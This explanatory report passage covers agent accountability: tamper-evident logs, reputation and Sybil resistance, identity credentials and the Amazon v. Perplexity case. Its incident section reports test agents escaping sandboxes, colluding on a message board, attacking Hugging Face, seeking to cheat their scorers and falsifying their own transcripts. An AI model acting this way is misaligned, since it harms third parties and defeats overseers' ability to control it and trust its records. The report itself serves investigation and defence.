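Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, who can then detect any change to earlier entries. Certificate Transparency uses public logs for a similar purpose.

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since an outsider received the hash, but not that the entry was true when written. An agent that can write its own log can write false entries. The component that carries out the agent's actions should therefore keep the log where the agent can't access it, and investigators should compare that log with the logs of the services the agent contacted.

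Such comparisons would be easier if companies recorded the same details in the same form. The IETF held a session on traceability at its November 2026 meeting, but agreeing on a standard could take years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested how well companies could answer the four questions. OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without open Internet access. Some agents exploited an unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, reached the Internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

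The evaluation organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR did not examine how OpenAI had traced the attack to itself, so the account of the tracing comes from the two companies.

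| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The agents carry out the attack |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence and connect the two investigations |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

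Hugging Face worked out fairly quickly that agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system carrying out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. But the company didn't know which model the system used, or even whether it was a commercial model or one anybody could download.

The network trail was also misleading, because the agents had taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and attacked from there. An investigator who stopped at the network address might have blamed that customer. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the program. It matched them with its own logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

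Hugging Face used AI to analyse the evidence and says this took hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's attack data from an attacker's, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

### How the companies found the source

OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how three pieces of evidence made the connection the next day:

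- **Credentials.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.
- **A hostname.** Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.
- **A storage account.** Hugging Face had also come across the same outside account where OpenAI had found the files.

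Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the same moment from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and realised that it was the source of the attack only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

The link came about a day after OpenAI's alert, 11 days after the first action Hugging Face recovered and a week after the last. OpenAI (2026) named its models publicly the following day. The link depended on both companies having kept evidence and being willing to compare it, and fingerprinting the model played no part. It also depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face, which a criminal operator would not have done.

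OpenAI could have acted much earlier. On 27 June its monitoring flagged agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to that server. OpenAI blocked the methods it had found and resumed its cyber tests two days later. It had enough information to trace the activity, but the people in charge of incident response did not appreciate its significance.

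### What the records could and couldn't show

To reconstruct what individual agents had done, METR used a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Agents could post to this board without logging in, according to Willison's timeline, and they signed messages with names they had made up, such as PHASEONE10841. To trace messages to agents, METR matched a random sample of 100 messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

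The reasoning in the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, working from the agents' actions, believed they had wanted to steal the answers to the tests. METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the tests were scored, because many of them believed their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to cheat.

These records had gaps. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR had to estimate it. Some activity was missing, partly because sandboxes had reset. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

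Some agents had also falsified their own transcripts by making them show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators, and the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

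METR's researchers could read only a small part of this material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR didn't catch any of them lying but isn't confident it would have noticed.

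## How can agents that have no shared history deal with one another?

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced an attack after it had happened. Such tracing does little to help an agent decide whether to pay a stranger now. Suppose Ana's agent needs a hotel room in Oslo and finds another agent that will book one if she pays €50 in advance. The two agents have never met and may never meet again, and €50 is too little to sue over.

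People with no shared history often rely on reputation, a record of a party's past behaviour that others can consult before dealing with it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, start from the fact that people who deal with each other repeatedly behave well so that they will be treated well later. Reputation gives strangers a similar incentive, because future customers can find out how earlier ones were treated. But a reputation is attached to an identifier, so it loses most of its value if one party can hold many identifiers at once, or can abandon one with a bad reputation and start again with another.

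### Many identities at once

Ana's agent could ask three other agents about the booking agent, but all three might belong to the booking agent's operator. This is a Sybil attack, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to prevent when no central authority vouches for identities.

Without such an authority, the only direct way for two identities to show that they belong to different parties is to do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, Ana's agent could send each identity a different computational puzzle, with a deadline that leaves a machine time to solve only one. Douceur proved that tests like this can keep out false identities only under three conditions:

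- **All parties have nearly equal resources.** The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. An attacker with 100 times that machine's power can therefore pass as 100 parties.
- **Everyone tests all identities at the same time.** Otherwise an attacker can pass as one identity, then use the same machine to pass as another.
- **Vouching requires more vouchers than there are dishonest parties.** If participants accept a newcomer on the word of five others, five dishonest parties can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like.

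Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. Many systems avoid the problem by implicitly relying on an authority. A system that identifies machines by their network addresses, for instance, depends on the organisations that assign those addresses. An authority must also ensure that nobody gets two identities, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for this. Doing so for people would mean proving that each applicant is a unique person.

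### Starting again under a new name

Even a party that uses only one identity at a time can cheat, abandon that identity and return as a newcomer. Whether it benefits from doing so depends on how the market treats newcomers.

Suppose the booking agent can gain an extra amount *g* by cheating now. Let V_E be the value of all its future business under its established identity, and V_N the value under a new one. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. If it cheats and changes its name, it gets g + δV_N. If it stays honest, it gets δV_E. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if

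g ≤ δ(V_E − V_N)

If cheating gains an agent €50 and δ is 0.9, an established identity must be worth at least €55.56 (€50 ÷ 0.9) more than a new one to deter cheating. If customers treat newcomers the same as established agents, the difference is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population of players meet in random pairs, and each player can cooperate or cheat. Cheating gains a player one unit. The chance that a player will still be in the game next time is δ. When players can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation if everyone cheats whoever cheated last time. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return with a clean record.

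A group can treat newcomers well and still deter cheating if everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one accidental mistake ends cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement produces much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment for a while.

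### What honest newcomers pay

Dues were already common online in 2001. Sellers on the auction site eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. Among people trading playing cards by post, the one without a reputation had to send first. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a long-lived player's average loss is about half the gain from a single act of cheating. Honest newcomers bear this loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

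A market could charge an entry fee instead. In the €50 example the fee would have to be about €56, and an honest agent that expected to earn only €40 would stay away, while a thief who expected to steal €500 would still pay. Friedman and Resnick show that differences in wealth cause the same problem. If a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one, the fee needed to deter the rich player is a hundred times the fee needed to deter the poor one, and it will keep the poor player out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to let each person obtain one anonymous identifier per market and never a replacement, which again requires an authority that can recognise a unique person.

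### Why copies make this harder

Douceur began his paper with a remark that people can have as many electronic personas as they have time and energy to create. Time and energy do limit a person, but an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in seconds, and each can hold a convincing conversation, make small purchases and write reviews. Computational puzzles are an especially poor test of whether agents have different operators, since some operators run their agents in data centres and others on a laptop.

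Copying also changes the calculation for cheap pseudonyms, because an agent that exists for one task has almost no future to protect. If its δ is 0.1, an established identity must be worth €500 more than a new one to deter a €50 theft. This is a good reason to attach reputations to operators, or at least to identifiers that outlast a task.

But a cheat can gain more from an identifier shared by many copies. Suppose a thousand copies of the booking agent earn an excellent record under one name, and then each takes €50 from a customer in the same minute. The gain is €50,000, so to deter this the established identity would have to be worth about €55,600 more than a new one. The copies can all finish before anybody complains, whereas a person who cheats customers one by one risks a complaint after the first.

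### A public register of reputations

In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a way for agents to look up strangers without relying on a company's platform. Their standard is for Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs, and it defines three public registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
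- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job.

The idea is to match security to what is at risk. Ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would call for a stronger check. An agent's entry in the identity registry is a token that its owner can sell, so someone could buy a good record and then exploit it.

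The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two similar blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. When Xia and colleagues surveyed the field in May, ERC-8004 was still a draft, and only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

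| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
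| Rated agents left with no feedback without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered on blockchains by October. Most registered agents are placeholders, so this figure is a poor guide to how many working agents there are.

### How easy the ratings are to fake

In the deployed registry for Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, the only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. The owner can get round this by opening another account. A published text of the standard required clients to get the agent's permission before leaving feedback, but conceded that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The deployed version dropped the permission requirement.

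The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. Some people use a scale of 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and 730 of the records on Base contain an agent's revenue. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so a single extreme rating can change it drastically. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

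Limiting ratings to 100 would stop that trick but wouldn't help much. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise its average to a target τ is

k = n(τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs one perfect rating to reach 90. One perfect rating was also enough for the median agent on all three blockchains. On Base, that rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with identifiable payments had received 70 cents.

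The Sybil figures need more caution. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source, but honest reviewers can share a source too, for instance if one platform set up all their accounts. Still, the largest groups of flagged reviewers moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automated rating than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

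The researchers recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a payment or task. These changes would raise the price of an attack. Requiring evidence of payment wouldn't stop an attack on its own, because the attacker can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee.

### Using payments as evidence

Payments are much harder to fake when the money has to go to somebody else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build ratings from payments that agents have already made. The team, mostly from the payments company Circle, studied 66 million payments over 157 days on x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web request. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

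Suppose Ana's agent already pays a weather service, and another buyer pays both that service and a booking agent. This creates a path from Ana's agent to the booking agent, and the path counts for more when more money has passed along each part of it. A fraudster can invent a thousand buyers to pay their own booking agent, but Ana's agent gives those buyers no weight until they also spend real money at a service it already uses.

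In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, the fraudster had to spend 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in total. Attacking a conventional "customers like you also bought" system cost 0.9 per cent. The best version also ranked first the provider that a buyer would choose next for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent for a ranking by number of customers.

This is the most convincing of the reputation schemes, but it measures what buyers choose, and they may choose badly. It assumes that the fraudster doesn't own any service the buyer already pays. It also can't rate anything for a buyer with no purchases, or rate a new provider with no customers in common, so newcomers still start at a disadvantage.

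Zhang and colleagues limit the loss instead of trying to predict it. In AgentValve, each agent limits how much it trusts each agent it knows. A payment to a stranger goes ahead only if there is enough unused trust along a chain of acquaintances. If honest agents extend $20 of trust in total to a fraudster, they can have at most $20 at risk with it, even if it creates 10,000 identities that trust each other without limit. The trust used in a deal can be reused only if the deal succeeds.

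The guarantee is strong, but approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents, several times the median x402 payment. The network also starts with a set of agents that everyone presumes honest. These agents are trust anchors, so the system still needs an authority of the kind Douceur described.

### Deposits, escrow and insurance

The booking agent could make up for its lack of a reputation by leaving a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. If a judge catches and proves cheating with probability *p*, a deposit of D deters an agent that cares only about money when

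g ≤ pD

If an agent can gain €50 by cheating and a judge catches four cheats in five, the deposit must be at least €62.50 to make cheating unprofitable on average. An honest agent gets its deposit back, whereas it would not get dues back. But an agent with 1,000 bookings in progress would have €62,500 tied up, and a judge could mistakenly take an honest agent's money. Friedman and Resnick note that entry fees, despite their faults, don't need a judge.

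In escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment until the work is done. This protects Ana from paying for work that isn't done and the booking agent from going unpaid. Someone still has to decide whether the work was done, and that can cost more than the work. Ramji and colleagues report that evaluators in one Ethereum escrow scheme may charge a minimum of around $1, a hundred times the median payment.

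It is cheaper to check only when somebody complains. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, the developers of a project called AgentChain describe a system for buying computation:

1. The client puts the payment in escrow.
2. The worker leaves a deposit, does the computation and returns the result.
3. For a limited time, anyone who thinks the result is wrong can dispute it.
4. The two sides repeatedly narrow down the part of the computation on which they disagree, until one step is left. For four billion steps this takes 11 rounds.
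5. The system checks that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

This works when a second machine can repeat the computation exactly, but agents can't use it to check whether a hotel was as quiet as the booking agent promised.

Insurance would pay Ana if the booking agent failed her. Friedman and Resnick warn that insured people take less care, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer would also have trouble setting a price, because it has the same difficulty as Ana in judging an agent with no history. The insurer could cover the operator instead, or rely on a large company that takes on the risk as a credit-card company does.

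Sometimes the parties can reduce the amount at stake. If Ana's agent needs 100 small searches, it can pay 50 cents after each one instead of €50 in advance. The other agent can then steal at most 50 cents, and it is deterred if its old identity is worth 56 cents more than a new one. This is harder to do with a hotel booking, which can't easily be divided into small purchases.

### Binding commitments

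An agent can also remove its own opportunity to cheat. Suppose two agents are bidding for the last room in a hotel. Neither wants to bid first, because the other could then bid one euro more. Each agent appends a long random number to its bid and publishes a hash of the result. The random number prevents a rival from finding the bid by hashing every likely price. After both hashes are public, the agents reveal their bids and random numbers. Anyone can check these against the hashes, so neither agent can change its bid undetected.

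An agent that expects to lose might refuse to reveal its bid, so the hotel would probably want a deposit as well. These tools often work best together.

Software can make commitments that people can't. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes examples such as an agent giving up certain actions or provably erasing part of its memory. Ana could send her financial history to a lender's agent and receive proof that the agent had deleted it after making a decision. An agent might also let another agent inspect its code and simulate its behaviour.

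However, a commitment binds only the copy that makes it. The lender could pass Ana's records to a second copy of the agent before the first one provably forgets them. To prevent this, the records must stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected environment whose code can't send them elsewhere, and Ana's agent must check that code before sending anything.

### Checking a result without seeing the data

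Agents can sometimes avoid sharing their data. Suppose three rival travel companies want to know whether together they have the 100 passengers needed for a group discount, but none wants to reveal its number. Each company's agent splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other agents. Each agent then adds the part it kept to the two it received and publishes the sum. The three published sums add up to the total number of passengers.

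| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 30 passengers | 70 | −55 | 15 | 30 |
| B's 45 passengers | −20 | 90 | −25 | 45 |
| C's 40 passengers | 10 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Published sum | 60 | 40 | 15 | 115 |

The published sums add up to 115, so the companies qualify. In practice the agents would draw the parts from a much larger range, so that a single part would reveal nothing.

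The method does not keep C's number secret if A and B share theirs, because they can subtract them from the total. An agent can also publish a false sum. More elaborate protocols require each agent to prove that it followed the rules, but no protocol can verify that a company really had 45 passengers.

Similar methods can compare two secret prices, or prove a fact about a health record without revealing the record. This cryptography is still too slow for many uses. ARIA's thesis suggests using secure hardware, which is faster but gives weaker guarantees, when little is at stake. It suggests cryptography for riskier deals that need little computation or can tolerate the delay.

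### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA is spending £49.8 million on turning such methods into tools that ordinary agents can use. It argues that finding a partner, negotiating and enforcing an agreement are expensive, and that AI agents could lower these costs enough to allow deals that nobody bothers with today. In one example, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents a few pence for the pollution the van causes in their street. ARIA wants agents to make such contracts directly, because a platform in the middle could see everything and set the fees.

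The tools would turn a user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, negotiate a shared policy with the other side, choose or design a protocol that enforces it, and report back in a form the user can check. ARIA is also funding theoretical research, including attempts to define security against prompt injection precisely enough to prove that a system has it.

The programme's main test will be the Arena, which ARIA describes as a physical space in Britain where agents will run small businesses that trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets aside an initial £8 million for prizes, including £1 million for each season. ARIA plans to score agents on both completing their tasks and following their security policies,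 so an agent couldn't win just by refusing every deal.

ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. So far it has chosen a first group of projects to fund, built a demonstration version and published an initial specification. The competition can't produce evidence about which methods work until it opens.

ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination separately from making agents capable and faithful to their users, even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". This seems only partly right. A secure contract can protect Ana from the other side's agent, but if a web page has hijacked her own agent, the contract will enforce the wrong deal. ARIA plans to work on protecting agents from manipulation during negotiations, and the teams paid to attack them should show how well that protection works.

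ARIA also acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might use it to collude against people. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had encrypted their messages to each other, investigators would have had much less to read.

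## Who should be able to learn which person or company stands behind an agent?

Escrow and encrypted contracts do little for a thousand customers if a booking agent has already taken €50 from each of them and disappeared. The customers will want somebody to sue, and a court can't order a program to pay. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, in which somebody authenticates a legal person, such as a human being or a company, and then links that identity to an agent instance or to particular actions. Authentication could involve checking a passport, for example.

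People who use agents to make scam calls have less to fear if nobody can connect the calls to them. Strangers are more willing to deal with an agent if they can pursue someone when the deal fails, just as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when a ride-hailing company has verified the driver. Identity binding would also help courts apply existing law, because it could provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

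A record of who stands behind an agent may need to name several parties. When an employee's agent causes harm, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them both may share the responsibility. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, so an agent's payments can often be traced to a person or company. But many services know their users only by a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system for identifying who is behind them.

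### Licence plates for agents

An agent can be bound to an identity without making that identity public. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's licence plate. A passer-by can write down the number, but only the registry connects it to an owner. A trusted intermediary could likewise connect an agent to the person or company behind it, as an Internet provider does when it identifies a customer for a criminal investigation.

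They leave open the hardest part of the design, which is who should be able to ask the intermediary for a name and on what grounds. If the intermediary gave names to every company with a complaint, it would protect hardly anyone's privacy, but if it always required a court order, it would be useless to someone who had lost €50. The intermediary could instead use the name without revealing it, for instance by passing on a demand for a refund.

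The intermediary's records would also attract thieves. Chan and colleagues accept that a leak could endanger people's safety, and that even the threat of losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. They conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

Another weakness of a licence plate is that everyone sees the same number. Although the number doesn't reveal the owner's name, anyone with enough cameras can use it to follow the car across a city and guess the owner from where the car is parked at night.

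### What an agent's requests reveal

An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than a car's movements can. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told their agent to find. The request might be for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

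Suppose those were Ana's instructions. The airline needs to know about the medical condition, the payment service the price limit, and the hotel the dates. None of them needs to know the rest or about the interview. But if her agent shows all of them the same identifier, anyone who can combine their records may be able to work out all of this, including that the hotel is next door to her employer's main competitor.

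Websites and data brokers have tracked people in this way for years. Flanagan worries that agents will give them more useful data, because a request can reveal what a person wanted, under what constraints, and which decisions she was willing to hand over. Some of the delegation proposals make this worse. In Prakash's protocol, for example, everyone who checks the chain can read the stated purpose of each handover.

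Flanagan stresses that a service can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user. The danger is that the extra information agents exchange to establish trust could identify the user. A key that the travel company uses for all its customers, as Web Bot Auth allows, reveals little about Ana, but an identifier for her own agent instance reveals much more if it stays the same across websites.

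### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, which let a person prove one fact from a document without showing the document. An ordinary certificate can't do this, because the holder shows every service the same signed text, which services can use to track the holder from one to another.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, apply the idea to one fact in particular, that the holder is a real person. They set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace the holder from one service to another, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. They leave the choice of cryptography open, but one common design works like this:

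1. Ana shows the issuer evidence that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before, such as a passport.
2. Her phone picks a long random number, *s*, and sends it to the issuer in a scrambled form. The issuer signs the scrambled form without learning *s*.
3. When Ana signs up with an airline, her phone computes a pseudonym by hashing *s* together with the airline's name.
4. Her phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed some number and that the pseudonym comes from that number and the airline's name.
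5. The airline checks the proof with the issuer's public key, and checks whether it has seen the pseudonym before.

pseudonym = H(*s*, name of the service)

If Ana signs up with the airline again, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the airline recognizes it. If she signs up with a hotel, the hotel's name yields a completely different pseudonym. The issuer can't compute either pseudonym because it never learned *s*.

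| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana is a person and has enrolled | Where she uses the credential |
| Airline | A person with a valid credential is signing up, and whether that credential has been used here before | Her name and her other accounts |
| Hotel | The same, under a different pseudonym | Whether the airline has the same customer |

The same method can prove other facts, such as that the holder lives in a particular country.

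### A real person behind the agent

Ana could use her credential to show that her agent works for a real person. If the agent misbehaves and she does nothing about it, the service can suspend her pseudonym, and she can't come back under a new one. Adler and colleagues add that a service could recognise when several agents have the same principal. For example, a buyer on an auction site might send ten agents with very low offers to persuade a seller that an item is worth little. The trick would fail if all ten had to show the same pseudonym.

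The issuer would also serve as the authority that Friedman and Resnick needed to limit each person to one identifier. Suspending a pseudonym could deter a seller who hopes to trade on the same site for years, but it would do little against a thief who plans to steal once and leave. It also doesn't compensate victims. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that most theories of liability for agents assume the injured party can sue the principal, and that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone to sue.

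Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity than people do. If the airline knows which company runs an agent, it can complain to that company, block it or sue it without learning anything about Ana. So for commercial agents, it seems reasonable to make the operator public and keep the principal hidden unless a court needs the name. This rule would expose Ana if she ran the agent herself, because she would be the operator. A personhood credential would be most useful in that case.

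Adler and colleagues hope the system can stay voluntary. They cite an economic argument that people with something good to reveal will reveal it, so others draw conclusions about those who stay silent. If most honest principals verify their agents, services will suspect the agents that remain unverified. That may be an effective way to expose bad actors, but it could also make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. Services would be unable to tell someone who refuses to enrol because she distrusts every issuer from someone with something to hide.

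### Lending, theft and the issuer

A personhood credential shows that an issuer once accepted somebody as a person, but not that the same person is still in control. Someone could enrol, open an account and hand it to a stranger's agent for money. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this on a large scale if a service lets people use one credential without limit. Spammers already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that are supposed to keep bots out.

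Limits make the business of lending credentials less attractive. If a service allows one account per credential, a fraudster who wants 1,000 accounts has to find 1,000 people willing to lend theirs, and each lender loses access when the service suspends the account. Issuers can also make credentials expire, or require holders to prove themselves again from time to time, though that makes credentials harder to use for people who aren't comfortable with technology.

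If people can quickly cancel a stolen credential and get another, thieves gain little from stealing one. But if replacement is too easy, a cheat whose credential is suspended can report it stolen and get a new one. Theft is also harder to notice in a private system, because the issuer can't see where anyone uses a credential.

The system also depends on the issuer. The zero-knowledge proof shows only that the issuer signed a number. It doesn't show that a person stood behind that number, so an issuer could secretly create credentials for its own use. An issuer that behaves well today might stop doing so under new management, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system built on passports would exclude many of them from the start.

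Some issuers scan the body instead of checking documents. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems for their users, describes one that scans the iris. People then don't need documents, but several governments have restricted data collection by Worldcoin, which scans irises, saying it broke local law. Some later lifted the restrictions.

Adler and colleagues prefer to have many issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. Nobody would depend on a single authority, and each person could hold only a few credentials. If a website accepted five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, one person could hold 15 accounts, which is enough to cheat in a small vote but not to impersonate a crowd.

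The promise that nobody can link Ana's accounts covers only the credential. Websites could still recognise her from her browser or email address. A dishonest website could also ask for a photo of her passport, supposedly to renew the credential, and many people would probably send it.

### Who decides which agents may use the web?

Systems for identifying agents could also concentrate power in the companies that check the identities. If Cloudflare and Akamai admitted only signed agents on an approved list, a developer whose agents weren't on it would lose access to much of the web at once, perhaps without any website owner having decided to block them. The charter text for the IETF's Web Bot Auth group warns against such "choke points".

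Supporters can reply that nobody needs permission to publish a key, and that websites can check signatures themselves or choose a different list. Companies like Cloudflare already block traffic based on network addresses and fingerprints, and a small operator blocked by mistake has no good way to show who it is. A signature would at least let it build its own track record.

All this is true of the protocol, but most website owners will probably keep the default settings their provider chooses. The argument about silence also applies here. Once most honest agents sign, an unsigned one will look suspicious, even though the draft tells websites to draw no conclusion from a missing signature. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, but they don't usually compete with them. A company that filters agents, however, might also sell agents or charge them for access.

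Individual websites can also be gatekeepers, and they may have commercial reasons to turn agents away. Flanagan points out that an agent threatens some existing businesses when it compares prices and pays without showing its user an advertisement.

### Does an agent have to disclose that it is one?

The main enacted rule is Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, it has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless this is obvious. The article should apply if Ana's agent phones a hotel and talks to the receptionist, but its wording doesn't seem to cover an agent filling in the hotel's booking form, because no person is on the other side. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help companies comply, but the article doesn't require anyone to name Ana.

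Since 2019, a narrower law in California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Members of the US Congress introduced disclosure bills in 2023, but these didn't become law. Adler and colleagues note that the bills would have required people to disclose only that they had used AI, not who had deployed it.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, tells organisations to keep people accountable for what their agents do, but compliance is voluntary.

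None of these rules gives a website a general right to know that a visitor is an agent. A website can try to create that right by contract, in its terms of use.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep out a shopping agent that didn't identify itself. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and told it to stop. According to Search Engine Journal, Amazon wanted Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their accounts, and so has the same permissions they do.

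Amazon already knew who the principals were because they had logged in. It wanted to know when an agent was shopping for them, and to be able to refuse the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold about a week later. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Chesney thought Amazon's refusal probably made the access unauthorized, whether or not its customers had given permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to *Power Ventures*, in which a company kept collecting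 Facebook users' data, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The CFAA forbids unauthorised "access", and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court held, on the facts presented, that the user accesses the website and the AI is only a tool. The judges also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the conclusion legally and technically right.

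The ruling is narrow because it concerned a preliminary order and, as Retail Insight Network notes, the court confined it to the evidence it had at the time. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the result could change if an operator's own servers connect to the website directly. Whether an agent breaks a hacking law might then depend on where it runs. An assistant in Ana's browser would be treated as her tool, but an agent that bought her the same ticket from a data centre might be breaking the law. The distinction is odd from Amazon's side, since either purchase would affect the company in the same way.

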